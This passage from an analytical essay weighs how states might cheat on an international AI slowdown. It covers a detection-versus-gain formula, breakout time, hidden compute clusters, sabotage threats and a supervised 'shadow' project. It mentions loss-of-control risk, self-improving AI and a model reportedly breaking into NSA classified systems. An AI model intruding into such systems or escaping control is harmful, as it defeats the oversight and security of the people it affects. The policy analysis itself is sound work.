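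The opposing argument is that fear lowers the limit governments agree on but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose two frightened governments set a limit well below the point where they think AI becomes dangerous. Each could gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it, because it alone would have the better model while both countries shared the extra risk. If they became more frightened, they would choose a lower limit and face the same temptation.

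This is a good objection to the idea that fear would make an agreement enforce itself. It applies best to small violations, since the danger grows as the cheater goes further. It also assumes that the cheater knows roughly where the danger begins. A government that had run similar models safely for years might well edge past the limit, but it would have little reason to do so if it thought the next training run might produce a model it couldn't control.

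A government may also fear its rival's AI more than its own. The Center for American Progress suggests that China's leaders might want a slowdown because an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten Communist Party rule. It notes that Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain "always under human control". But it thinks the party probably sees a rushed American model as the main danger and believes it can manage China's own labs. A government with that view could sincerely want an agreement to restrain American companies while trusting its own agency to work safely in secret.

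A state that preferred mutual restraint but doubted its rival might also start a secret programme, with a small team and some hidden chips, in case the agreement collapsed. If the rival found them, it would probably not believe they were only a precaution.

### What deterrence requires

A government that still wants to cheat has to consider what happens if others find out. Let *G* be what it gains if the programme stays hidden, *C* what it loses if others detect it, and *p* the probability of detection. On average, cheating pays if

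(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C*, or equivalently *p* < *G* / (*G* + *C*).

If *G* is 10 and *C* is 30, cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below 25 per cent.

Even weak monitoring can reach that level if the programme takes long enough. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent each month, the cumulative chance passes 25 per cent in the sixth month and reaches 46 per cent after a year and 71 per cent after two. A government that reasoned this way would therefore not start a project that needed longer than six months.

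This kind of deterrence fails when the prize is very large. If *G* is 1,000 and *C* is still 30, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 97 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of detection each month, it would take almost six years to reach that level. Other governments could threaten a harsher punishment, but the harshest ones risk a war that would hurt those governments too, and the violator might not believe the threat.

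Fear of losing control reduces *G*. Suppose a controlled system would be worth 10, but there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 50. Then *G* is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1, and a detection probability of just over 3 per cent is enough to deter cheating. If the loss were 60, *G* would be negative and the government wouldn't want the programme even with no chance of detection. A government would be hardest to deter if it expected AI to bring it dominance and was confident it could control the AI.

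Other countries can also reduce *G* by making themselves harder to defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. The paper presents this as an alternative to a slowdown, but governments could pursue both. A secret code-breaking programme would gain less against a country that had replaced its weak encryption and repaired its most important software.

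The formula assumes that the violator loses its prize when others detect the programme. If they detect it too late, the violator keeps *G* but incurs *C*, so cheating is worthwhile whenever *p* is below *G*/*C*. If *G* is larger than *C*, even certain detection won't deter cheating.

### Detection in time to respond

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, after it starts cheating, to gain an advantage that others can no longer offset. American officials used this idea to defend the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, saying it would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

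Arms control doesn't require inspectors to catch every violation. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate that verification of the INF Treaty would be effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. For an AI agreement, this means that

time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time.

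As calculated earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 33 months for a training run that 100,000 could finish in 100 days. Suppose the finished model would give its owner a lasting advantage, and that other governments need six months to agree on and carry out a response. They would then have 27 months to find the site. If they had a 5 per cent chance of detecting it each month, they would have a 75 per cent chance of finding it in time. A site with 100,000 chips would finish before they could stop it, even if they found it on the first day of training. They would have to find it while workers were still building it or the chips were still on their way.

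Under Nitze's standard, a training run can also be illegal without being significant. A run just above MIRI's limit would produce a model far behind the frontier, though it might still matter as a sign of the government's intentions. It is much harder to say how capable a model must be before it can rapidly improve itself, and governments that disagree about that will also disagree about which violations are significant.

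### A hidden programme against slowed or halted developers

A small programme could overtake developers that had stopped completely but would struggle to overtake those that had only slowed down. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on this difference. The plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), while letting openly declared AI improve. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones.

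The hidden Chinese project in the group's scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly 100 million are doing AI research in the open. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage. Leading labs might otherwise finish that work in a year or two, but the hidden project has only 1/200 as many research chips as the open developers. If research speed were proportional to computing power, it would need 200 years to match one year of their work. If speed rose only with the square root of computing power, it would need about 14.

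The square-root assumption is only an illustration, but it is useful for comparing a slowdown with a halt. The table shows how far each side's methods would advance in ten years, measured in years of progress at the pre-agreement pace.

| Agreement | Open developers | Hidden programme, no leaks | Hidden programme that copies every open advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research continues at a quarter of its old speed | 2.5 | 0.7 | Up to 3.2 |
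| Open research stops | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under a slowdown without leaks, the hidden programme falls further behind. If it copies everything the open developers discover and adds its own ideas, it could end up with better methods than theirs but far fewer chips. Plan A would make research public and so allow this copying, which is why the group wants to hold back algorithms rather than computing power.

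A halt would stop the leaks, but the hidden programme would slowly move ahead of everyone else. Its 0.7 years of progress might matter very little if the labs had stopped five years short of AI that can do research by itself, but would cover most of the remaining distance if they had stopped one year short. An early halt would therefore be safer against secret programmes than a late one.

If the halted side kept its chips, it could also catch up quickly. At full speed, its developers would make up 0.7 years in about eight months. The violator would have to do something irreversible within that time, or already have an AI that improved itself faster than the others could work. But if the agreement had required governments to destroy most of their chips, even a modest hidden cluster might be the largest in the world.

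These delays also limit how long an agreement should try to last, because a slowdown gives a secret programme as much extra time as it gives safety research. Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander argues that the US and China should get what they want from Plan A within a decade or two, because by then a secret programme might be close to success, the agreement might have collapsed for unrelated reasons, and better chips and algorithms might have made dangerous training possible on academic hardware.

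### Whether the advantage would be decisive

A country that was ahead in AI would still need to turn its lead into power over others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, a state could subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance by suddenly wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. At the higher level, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, it could neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons and dictate terms.

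*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the greater advantage might arise. A superintelligent system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. But the paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had devised them, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead.

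A secret programme would have particular trouble reaching a strategic monopoly. Its AI might design an excellent missile defence, but building and testing it would take an arms industry, which the government would have to hide from satellites as well as hiding the data centre.

Cyberattacks and code-breaking do not require such an industry. Given how quickly Mythos reportedly got into the NSA's classified systems, an agency with a much stronger secret model might read its rival's messages for years. That would be a serious loss for the rival and might decide a crisis or a war, but it falls well short of permanent domination. The rival might not be able to end the advantage quickly through espionage, because it would first have to learn that the model existed. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for a large programme that reaches rapid self-improvement first, but much weaker for one that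 only produces better hacking tools.

A weak programme could still cause great harm if others overestimated it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

### From sanctions to sabotage

In 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after governments had detected a violation. He argued that a potential violator would fear discovery only if it expected others to respond.

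The mildest responses to a violation are a private protest and a demand for inspection. Sanctions are stronger, but they often take years to hurt, and a secret AI programme might need only months. The other parties could also resume their own training, which would be quick and fully within their power. But that would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent, so a violator might expect them to hesitate.

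Hendrycks and colleagues propose a stronger threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might spoil its training runs with covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Each state knows this, so it doesn't try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already close to this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

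A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project without a treaty, and the threat is fairly believable. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that states would rationally see such a project as a reason for military intervention. That also makes the threat dangerous, because sabotage could start the war that everyone wanted to avoid.

*AI 2040* includes a similar arrangement, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's computing power, but only by losing their own. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objected that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a dangerous advance in AI would be a matter of opinion among experts who often disagree. The critic also argued that a country could use the threat for other purposes, and that China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' computing power if its economy depended less on AI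 chips than America's. Another objection was that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that happens, apart from the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. The group replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present race, and that it would welcome a better procedure.

Secrecy further weakens the threat of sabotage, since saboteurs need to know where their target is, and the sites that matter most here are the ones nobody has found. Destroying the declared data centres instead could help a cheating state, because its hidden chips might then be most of those left.

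An attack may also just delay a programme or drive it deeper into hiding. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded the secret enrichment work that inspectors later missed. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A delay would be worth more in AI if the other side used it to get ahead or improve its defences. But destroying the building where an agency trained a model may not destroy the model, because the agency can keep copies elsewhere.

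### A supervised project to estimate what a hidden one could do

The longer an agreement lasted, the less anyone would know about what a secret programme might have achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher discusses a possible remedy, a closely supervised "shadow" project. International authorities would give a team only as many chips as they thought a secret programme could have and see how far it got. If the team made little progress in two years, governments could worry less about small hidden sites. If it made a lot of progress, they could lower the limits or search harder.

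The researcher is undecided about the project, which resembles hiring friendly hackers to test a company's security but might also mean that "the good guys should chase a ghost off a cliff". The supervised team would be doing the forbidden research and might lose control of the result. Its discoveries would also be extremely useful to a real secret programme, and any American or Chinese member could take them home.

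The results would be only as accurate as the guess about hidden chips. If the team had 100,000 chips and the real programme had 500,000, the real programme would do research more than twice as fast as the team, under the square-root assumption. A single team might also miss an idea that another group would find. The authorities could allow for this by giving the team extra chips, but the team might then become the most advanced AI project in the world.
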